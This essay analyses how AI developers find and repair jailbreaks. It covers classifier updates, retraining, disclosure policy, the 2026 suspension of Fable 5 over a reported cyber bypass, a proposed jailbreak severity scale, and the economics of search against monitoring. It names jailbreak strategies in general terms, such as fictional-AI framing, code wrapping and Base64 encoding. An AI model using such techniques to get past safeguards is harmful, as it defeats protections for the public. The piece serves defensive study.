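Unlike most fixes, removing a permission can work against attacks that nobody has found yet. GPT-Red attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office and cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the software allowed. If the software had refused any price below what the shop paid for the item, the attack would still have worked on the model but done little damage. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues for hard limits like this on agents, since filters that work only most of the time will eventually let something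 through. But removing permissions can also make an agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from what it is allowed to do.

Operators can combine fixes, using the quick ones while they prepare the slow ones. Suppose attackers succeed 100 times a day and a retrained model will be ready in 90 days. An operator that only waits for the new model will suffer 9,000 successful attacks. If it updates a classifier after 14 days and the update stops 95% of the attacks, the total falls to 1,780. If it also bans accounts from the second day, and the bans prevent 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the total is about 1,100.

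Most of those 1,100 attacks happen in the first two weeks. Finishing the classifier a week earlier would prevent about 400 of them, while raising its block rate from 95% to 99% would prevent only about 180. In a case like this, releasing a decent fix early is more useful than delaying it to make it excellent.

### Learning from a few attacks

A classifier that is never updated can do badly on new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a test of LlamaGuard-8B, a model that screens other models' inputs and outputs, on three kinds of jailbreak it had not seen. It detected 50% of the attacks that wrapped a request in instructions for a fictional AI, 20% of those that hid it in program code, and 12% of those that wrote it in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols.

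*Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposed updating defences quickly as new jailbreaks appear, rather than expecting a defence to stop every jailbreak in advance. The operator watches for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples, has a language model write many variants. The operator then trains a classifier on the variants, and the classifier can learn to recognise the jailbreak's strategy as well as its particular wording.

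Later work has moved this idea into live products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small, 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that its developers updated six times while it was screening real traffic. A second system runs behind the classifier and looks for two kinds of failure: new forms of jailbreak, and harmful subjects that the classifier does not yet cover. Once a failure is confirmed, three AI agents work on an updated version. The team also released test sets for three of the jailbreak techniques and three of the subjects, because the usual benchmarks do not grow as new attacks appear.

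Confirming each failure before training a classifier on it also matters for security. If the classifier learned from everything that looked suspicious, an attacker could send harmless material made to look like an attack until the classifier began to block ordinary users.

Developers disagree about how much quick updates can achieve. Google has said that it does not consider disclosure programmes the right way to address jailbreaks, partly because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both positions are plausible because they concern different goals. An operator can often block a known technique quickly, but the model's underlying tendency to comply remains, and another technique may exploit it.

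### Retraining on attacks

Retraining addresses that tendency directly. Over about six months, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

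These models differ in other ways, so training on attacks may not account for the whole improvement, and the figures are OpenAI's own. Still, a fall this large in a known class of attack is hard to explain if the training had no effect. The fall also happened over several releases, which suggests that developers can make retraining routine.

If each attempt has a success rate just under 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an almost two in three chance of succeeding at least once. An operator that retrains its model therefore still needs classifiers and limits on permissions.

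### Testing the repair

The operator has to measure the effect of a repair on ordinary use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. For a classifier, the main side effect is false positives. Suppose a service handles 10 million coding requests a day, and a new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them, or 50,000. If attackers had been using the bypass 100 times a day, the operator would interrupt 500 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an attack can do and on what happens to the flagged requests. Sending them to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing them.

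The operator then retests the attack itself. To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 0.5%, it needs about 600 attempts without a success. It also needs an adaptive test, because the repair may have blocked only the original wording. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team that relies only on synthetic tests can overfit its classifier to them. They recommend adding regular human red teaming and tests of the whole deployed system.

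After a weakness is fixed, the attack that exploited it remains useful as a regression test. The operator replays the attack after every change to check that the weakness has not returned. Replay tests reveal little about new attacks, but they are good at catching accidental failures in safeguards. For example, sending one known attack through Anthropic's contractor platforms each day would probably have exposed, almost at once, the gap in its weapons classifiers that lasted 11 months.

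### Whom to tell

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so reporting it to only one developer may leave the others exposed. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised proposals by 34 authors for a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. They also asked developers to protect good-faith researchers, because many stay silent for fear of legal trouble.

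More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, the route was a bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms covered even weaknesses it had already fixed, and it was unclear whether a participant could warn another developer. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

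Secrecy is useful because publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

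Both men look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from freer terms. But what they propose has worked for conventional software for decades, and it would make it harder for a developer to ignore a report. Anthropic already has one similar programme, which lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government had forced the model offline, and it does not pay for reports.

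### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

In the weeks before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic's teams attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic said at launch that it did not expect the safeguards to be perfect.

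The search had produced some warnings. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model, which reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that there was "no universal jailbreak" if the jailbreak worked on only a limited range of requests. But that statement gives little idea of how quickly skilled testers had made progress.

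After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company never refused to fix anything, and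 that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

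Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power applied, since users reach the models remotely and nobody exports them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

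### How serious was the bypass?

Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone who learned the technique could have used one of the world's most capable hacking tools. The official who spoke to Axios described a jailbreak of Mythos itself, which would have been much weaker evidence about Fable 5's safeguards.

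Anthropic called the bypass narrow and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named for the exploit test, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

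The bypass had reached what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A jailbreak can therefore get a blocked request answered without producing anything dangerous.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. Its claim is specific, and others can check it by running the same tests on the models it named. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Officials gave no public technical evidence for their claim about the full abilities of Mythos. But the researchers' examples do not show the limits of the technique. A method that gets past a classifier on a mild request sometimes works on a more harmful one, and nobody outside the companies and the government can tell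 how far anyone tested this.

Neither side was neutral. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and its relations with the administration had already broken down because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model's answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the product sends those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber reports that the researchers also confirmed the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not say this.

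The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been without it for nearly three weeks, and for two of those weeks the partners who used Mythos 5 to defend their software had no access to that model. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, this loss of access served to block help that people could get from other models anyway.

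An outside test after the repair was encouraging. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI on 29 July, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

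The episode shows that much of the search for weaknesses begins only at release. Anthropic said the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to break a new model, they would add 10,000 hours of searching, probably more than was done before release. Most would be less skilled than AISI's staff, but they would try different things. The testers before release had also concentrated on universal jailbreaks, and no one has shown that the Amazon bypass was one, so it does not prove that they searched poorly. It is still a reason for developers to expect outsiders to find something within days, and to agree beforehand with the government on what each of them will do about it.

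No such agreement existed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards".

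### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Conventional software has a common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

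An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain measures how much more attackers can do with it than with the tools they already have. Breadth measures how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique, so a jailbreak that is already public receives the full score.

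The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if no quick repair exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but it cannot be lower. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak could receive a high total because it is famous and easy to use.

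Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model does the same today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker could use one instead.

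The Amazon bypass would rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, which implies no capability gain, and near the top of the scale by the officials' account, which implies high capability gain and breadth. A shared scale would have narrowed the dispute to whether other available models can do the same thing. Testers would still have had to check, but they can do that in a day or two. The scale might have given the government grounds for a response between doing nothing and shutting off both models.

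Whoever answers the question would still need both sides' trust. Anthropic drafted a scale, and its first test is the one Anthropic had used to defend itself. The test is reasonable, but Resilient Cyber points out that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and suggests that an independent standards group take it over. Resilient Cyber's author helped found one candidate, a scoring project at the security non-profit OWASP. CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks themselves and try them on other companies' models.

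Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale doesn't account for where the model is in use. The same jailbreak can do much more harm in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS has the same fault, and the US government recently stopped using it to set deadlines for repairs, partly because a high score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. CNAS's own proposal covers part of this gap, since one of its four axes, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout an extended task by an agent.

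Measuring capability gain against whatever else is available creates a further problem. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of every other model receive lower severity ratings, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous. The rating correctly reflects how much harm one more repair would prevent, but it is a poor measure of the total danger, which a government would need to track separately.

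In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

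## What does each approach cost, and when is it cheaper to wait and react?

A severity scale helps an operator choose which weakness to repair first. The operator must also decide how much to spend on looking for weaknesses and how much on responding quickly to attacks. The right split depends on the cost of each approach and on how much harm attackers do in the meantime.

### What the operator pays for

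Compute is the most visible cost of automated search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

Checking the results can cost more than producing them. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive language models on 95 flaws in ordinary software, all previously found by an AI system from the researchers' company, AISLE. Three of the models together found 70 of the flaws for $66, or less than a dollar each. But even after automatic screening, the ten models produced about four findings for every known flaw they identified. If an engineer spends half an hour on each finding, at $100 an hour, checking costs about $200 per flaw. That figure would probably be higher for typical code, because every file set in the benchmark contained a known flaw.

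Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already have to handle many more security reports. Willison (2026) reproduced a comment in which one of them, Willy Tarreau, said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

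A search also creates attack knowledge that can leak. If an operator has 50 unrepaired jailbreaks on file, one thief or careless employee could release them all at once, which would save attackers much of their work. OpenAI, for instance, has to guard both GPT-Red and the attacks it produces.

The cost of monitoring grows with traffic, because a classifier has to read every message. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and the newest adds about 1%. That 1% is $10 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion running its models, and $10,000 for one that spends $1 million. The cost of a thorough search depends much less on the number of users, so a small operator may find it far more expensive than monitoring.

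Monitoring also takes reviewers' time and interrupts legitimate users. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can interfere with harmless work, and it lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Users lose some privacy too, and protecting it limits what the operator can learn. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model answer the last message of past ChatGPT conversations, to forecast how often it would break the rules in real use. The company used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. If people who plan to misuse a model are more likely to opt out, such a sample will understate misuse.

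Finally, an operator that relies on monitoring has to accept whatever harm happens before it responds.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model puts these costs on one scale. Suppose attackers find λ weaknesses a year, and each causes harm worth *h* per day. The operator takes *D* days to detect the attacks and another *R* days to repair the weakness. Without any search, the harm each year is

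λ × (D + R) × h.

If a search finds a share *s* of these weaknesses first, and the operator repairs them before anyone uses them, it prevents

s × λ × (D + R) × h.

An active search pays for itself if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers exploit 12 weaknesses a year, and each causes $20,000 of harm a day for the 10 days between the first attack and the repair. If a search finds half of these weaknesses before attackers do, its break-even cost is 0.5 × 12 × 10 × $20,000, or $1.2 million a year.

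Search and monitoring partly substitute for each other, so an operator that is already good at one can expect to gain less from improving the other. If the operator halves its response time to five days, the most it can spend on search and still break even falls to $600,000. Responding one day faster saves $240,000 a year without search but only $120,000 with it.

A single slow detection can account for most of the yearly harm. Suppose 11 of the 12 weaknesses last 10 days each, but monitoring misses the twelfth for 200 days. The yearly harm rises from $2.4 million to $6.2 million. If the search is as likely to find the twelfth weakness as any other, it is now worth $3.1 million. An operator that calculates *D* only from the attacks it caught quickly will spend too little on search.

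The share *s* counts only weaknesses that attackers would have found. A search might turn up 100 weaknesses in a year, including six of the 12 that attackers would have found. If each repair costs $5,000, the operator spends $470,000 on 94 repairs that prevented no attacks that year, which leaves at most $730,000 for the search. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied the Chromium and Firefox browsers, adds that a report is valuable only if attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it.

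### Harm that happens once

The model doesn't fit harms that are complete as soon as they occur. In the model, harm builds up day by day, so a faster response always saves something. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses an AI system to cause a disaster costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A search that halves the chance is worth $5 million a year, but cutting detection time from ten days to an hour is worth nothing if detection starts only after the disaster.

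These numbers are invented too, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones. An expected value also understates the problem, because most companies could not pay for a $10 billion disaster.

Monitoring still helps if it acts before the harm is complete, as a blocking classifier can. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it places safeguards along the whole chain. If an attacker needs two months to turn a model's answers into a weapon, an operator that notices after ten days can ban the account and alert the authorities. But the operator cannot take back the answers, and the attacker may be able to finish without the model.

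### The theory of reactive security

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives conditions under which a defender who only reacts does almost as well as one who plans ahead, although security professionals usually advise companies to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The model represents a system as a network of states, such as "the attacker controls the web server", joined by steps from one state to another. Some states carry a reward, such as a database of credit card numbers. The defender divides a fixed budget *B* among the steps, and money spent on a step raises the attacker's cost of taking it. In each round, the defender divides the budget, an attacker who can see the division chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path the attacker took.

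The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system. It spends money only on defending against steps that attackers have already used, and it spends more on steps that they use often or that are cheap to defend against. It shifts its budget gradually, based on all past attacks rather than just the latest one.

The main theorem compares this defender with the best fixed plan, chosen with complete knowledge of the system. After *T* rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender is higher by at most

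B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + m)/T.

Here *E* is the number of steps in the network, and *m* is the average of 1/*w*, where *w* measures how hard a step is to defend. With 100 steps and *m* = 1, the gap is at most about 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. A second theorem gives a similar result for the attacker's return per dollar spent.

Reacting can even work better than planning when the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose 100 doors look alike and only one leads to anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one must divide the budget equally, so an attack costs a hundredth of what it would if the whole budget protected the right door. A reactive defender learns which door matters by watching where the attackers go.

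AI systems only partly meet the theorem's conditions. The defender has to survive each attack, which is realistic when a chatbot swears at customers but not when it helps someone build a biological weapon. Barth and colleagues warn that after a catastrophic attack there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned. The defender must also be able to move its budget freely. An operator can quickly switch computing power from one classifier to another, but it cannot assign a virologist's work to a fraud investigator, and retraining a model takes weeks or months.

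The theorem also requires the defender to see the attacks, and an AI operator may fail to meet this condition without knowing it. The reactive algorithm spends nothing on defending against a step in an attack until it has seen an attacker use that step. If monitoring catches one kind of attack and misses another, the operator will keep strengthening its defences against the first while attackers use the second unopposed. An operator that spent only where monitoring raised flags would have spent nothing on Anthropic's contractor platforms during the 11 months when the weapons classifiers there were off.

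The theorem assumes that spending never closes a path and only makes it more expensive, which fits language models better than ordinary software. A software patch can close a path completely, but safeguards on a language model often just add work for the attacker, as Claude's did when Anvil attacked them.

The theorem compares the reactive defender only with a plan that stays fixed or, in an extension, changes a set number of times. An operator that attacks every new version of its system and repairs what it finds is more flexible than that, and the theorem does not show that reacting would do as well. The theorem also measures the attacker's profit, not the victim's loss. Lower profits are meant to drive attackers elsewhere, but they may not deter someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake.

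### Waiting for the weakest link to show itself

Böhme and Moore (2010) reach a similar conclusion from a different model, the iterated weakest link. (This is Rainer Böhme, not the Marcel Böhme who studied fuzzing.) In this model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a defence against each. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of which attack is cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows what each attack costs and uses the cheapest one the defender hasn't blocked, provided it is profitable.

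A moderately uncertain defender that can invest only once buys 12 defences, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31.2% return on its security spending. If it can add defences later, it starts with nine and waits for attacks to show which others it needs. Attacks then occur in 6.1% of rounds, but the return rises to 52.8% because the defender wastes less money on threats that never materialise.

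At a higher level of uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy defences buys none, and attackers strike in every round. A defender who can react buys seven defences and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds. So at this level of uncertainty, defending is worthwhile only for a defender who can react.

The model fits what happened when British banks introduced chip and PIN cards. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present faster than the banks had foreseen. Attackers on language models can similarly switch techniques when an operator blocks their favourite one.

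In this model, a defender can pay for a search to gain information. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. In the original model's results, a defender who can react earns 35.2% when uncertainty is high and 52.8% when it is moderate. A search that reduced uncertainty from high to moderate would be worthwhile if it cost less than the difference.

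In the model, the defender loses $25,000 per attack on a $1 million asset, so no single attack is ruinous. Waiting makes the most sense for AI failures that are similarly small, easy to notice and quick to fix. If a shop's chatbot occasionally gives undeserved discounts, the shop can block the tricks customers use and leave the rest alone.

Böhme and Moore also leave out harm to other people. When a criminal uses a language model to defraud someone, the victim bears most of the loss. If the operator in the break-even example bore only a tenth of the harm, search would be worth $120,000 a year to the operator but still $1.2 million to society as a whole. The operator could then rationally choose to wait, even if waiting is bad for the public.

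### Does finding flaws help at all?

The break-even model assumes that finding a weakness first helps. Rescorla questioned this for ordinary software in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). When a company publishes a fix, attackers learn where the flaw is, and many users install the fix late or never. Keeping the flaw secret does harm only if an attacker later discovers it.

Let *p* be the chance of that rediscovery. Let *Cpriv* be the harm done while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and *Cpub* the harm done after publication. Reporting the flaw leads to a cost of *Cpub*, while silence leads to an expected cost of p × (Cpriv + Cpub). Reporting therefore reduces harm only if

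p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

*p* has to exceed 50% if the two kinds of harm are equal, and 91% if private attacks do a tenth as much harm as public ones.

The argument is much weaker for an AI system that runs on the operator's own computers. The operator can repair it for everyone at once and doesn't have to say what it changed, so *Cpub* may be very small. Suppose word of a repair leads to $10,000 of harm, while attackers who found the weakness first would do $200,000 of harm, as in the break-even example. The repair is then worthwhile if the chance of rediscovery is above about 4.8%, ignoring the cost of the repair itself. Rescorla's worry applies more strongly to open-weight models, because old copies stay vulnerable, and to jailbreaks that also work on other companies' models.

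Rescorla also argues that if a program contains so many flaws that removing some makes no noticeable difference, attackers will find others. He studied 1,391 flaws and found only weak evidence that the number left to find was shrinking. Even on the most favourable reading, it would take about two and a half years for half the flaws to be found.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* replied with cleaner data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced 140 flaws through 7.5 years of source code and found that 87 were already present in the version they started from. Reports of these older flaws declined over time, but slowly: their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. This is close to Rescorla's most favourable figure, so the two sides disagree more about whether the evidence establishes a decline than about how fast it is.

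Later evidence supports Ozment and Schechter. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable. A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws, and none of these studies fully measures search effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

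### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla assumed that people find flaws more or less at random. On a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the flaws he found were strongly correlated with those others were likely to find. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that more than one person had reported independently. He found 14 among the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder, or 7.7%. He considered this an underestimate because he could count only duplicate reports that arrived before Microsoft released a fix, usually within three months. If the rate stayed constant at 7.7% every three months, people would rediscover about 27% of flaws within a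 year. The true figure might be lower, since the easiest flaws probably produce most of the early duplicates.

Two well-meaning finders may also overlap more in the flaws they find than a finder and an attacker do. In a study discussed by the security company Flashpoint, the research organisation RAND found a low rate of overlap and suggested that people who hunt flaws for private use may look for different ones from people who intend to report them. Flashpoint doubts that RAND had the dates it needed to measure the rate properly. But RAND's suggestion is plausible for AI systems, where bounty hunters look for whatever the rules reward, and none of Anthropic's jailbreak bounties would have paid anyone for discovering that Claude could be used to staff a fraudulent dating app.

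AI tools appear to be making duplicates more common. Tarreau said the kernel team had begun to see them every day, which had never happened before. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to "treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, has called these flaws "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

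Results from controlled tests are more mixed. In the AISLE benchmark, the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, and 21 flaws were so easy that all ten models found them. But Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, which removed much of the difficulty. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested stronger models, with the same kind of help, on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

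Both tests used flaws that an AI system had already found, so they are weak evidence about the average flaw. They are more relevant to an operator that searches with AI, because it needs to know whether attackers with similar tools would find the same flaws. Such attackers often would find the easy ones, so an operator that finds an easy flaw automatically should assume that attackers will soon find it too, and should repair it without delay.

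### Are there too many jailbreaks to remove?

Jailbreaks could be the extreme case of Rescorla's argument about supply. If attackers find equally good jailbreaks at random, removing one of 1,000 makes their search only 0.1% longer, while removing one of two doubles it.

Whether it makes sense to wait and react depends on what counts as one jailbreak. Blocking a single wording achieves almost nothing, but there seem to be far fewer underlying strategies than wordings. When Anthropic compared people with Anvil on its biological classifiers, people had found 83% of the strategies Anvil found, and Anvil had found 62.5% of the strategies people found.

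These rates are much higher than the 7.7% for Microsoft's flaws, but the comparison is loose because the two searches were not independent and a strategy is broader than a software flaw. Even so, the overlap suggests that when an operator blocks a whole strategy, it often removes something attackers would have used.

The benefit of removing an attacker's easiest strategy depends on the next-best option. Suppose the easiest strategy takes 10 hours. Removing it adds one hour to the attacker's work if the next one takes 11 hours, and 90 hours if the next one takes 100. An operator may need to remove several easy strategies before attackers notice much difference, so the early repairs can look useless even when the whole programme is worthwhile.

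Anthropic made attacks harder by updating its classifiers, and OpenAI did so by retraining its models. Neither result would be likely if there were an unlimited supply of equally good attacks.

However, new AI models may introduce new weaknesses as old ones are fixed. At least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years, so a flaw removed at the start usually stayed removed. AI developers replace their models far more often. They can reuse their classifiers and the attacks they train on, but a new model's added abilities and tools can each bring weaknesses that no earlier search could have found.

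### What cheap attacks change

Automation makes attacks cheaper for both attackers and operators. If it lets attackers in the break-even example find 120 weaknesses a year instead of 12, the harm without search rises to $24 million a year. If attackers also use tools like the operator's, the two will find more of the same weaknesses, and *s* might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The break-even for search then rises from $1.2 million to $19.2 million, while each search costs less.

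Operators also lose more by waiting when attacks are cheap to run. However, automated attacks may be easier to notice because they can produce thousands of failed requests.

The calculation assumes that the operator can repair ten times as many weaknesses just as quickly. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repair as a queue and concludes that faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defence. The standard formula for a simple queue shows why. If weaknesses arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per week, and a team can repair *c* per week, the average time from arrival to repair is 1/(c − a) weeks.

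A team that can repair 10 weaknesses a week takes an average of half a week to fix each one after it arrives if 8 arrive per week, two weeks if 9.5 arrive, and ten weeks if 9.9 arrive. If 12 arrive every week, the backlog grows by about 100 a year. So a successful search can lengthen *R* for every weakness in the queue, including those that attackers are already using.

To avoid this, the operator can first repair the weaknesses that monitoring shows are under attack, so that their repair time no longer depends on how many findings the search produces. Weaknesses that could lead to irreversible harm also belong at the front of the queue, even if nobody has used them yet. For the rest, once the repair team is fully occupied, the next dollar does more good spent on repair than on further search.

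## When can only one of the two be used?

An operator can divide its budget between search and monitoring only if it can do both. The developer of an open-weight model has no traffic to monitor, and many businesses will not let a provider keep records of their traffic. Search is also limited, because a tester cannot test for a harm that nobody has described or reproduce six months of real use in a week.

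### Models that anyone can run

Once other people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer cannot ban a user, add a classifier or recall the model. A company that sells access to such a model can monitor its own customers, but an attacker can avoid this by downloading the model.

A weakness in an open-weight model can therefore last much longer. In the break-even example, each weakness caused $20,000 of harm a day for 10 days, or $200,000. If the same weakness remained useful to attackers for a year, it would cause $7.3 million of harm, so preventing it before release would be worth more than 36 times as much.

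Users can remove a model's refusals with a modest amount of extra training, and they can leave out any separate classifier. The developer's search therefore has to include removing the refusals and measuring what the model can then do, as well as testing whether it refuses dangerous requests. If the model is too dangerous without its refusals, the developer can try to remove the dangerous ability, for instance by leaving some material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the model.

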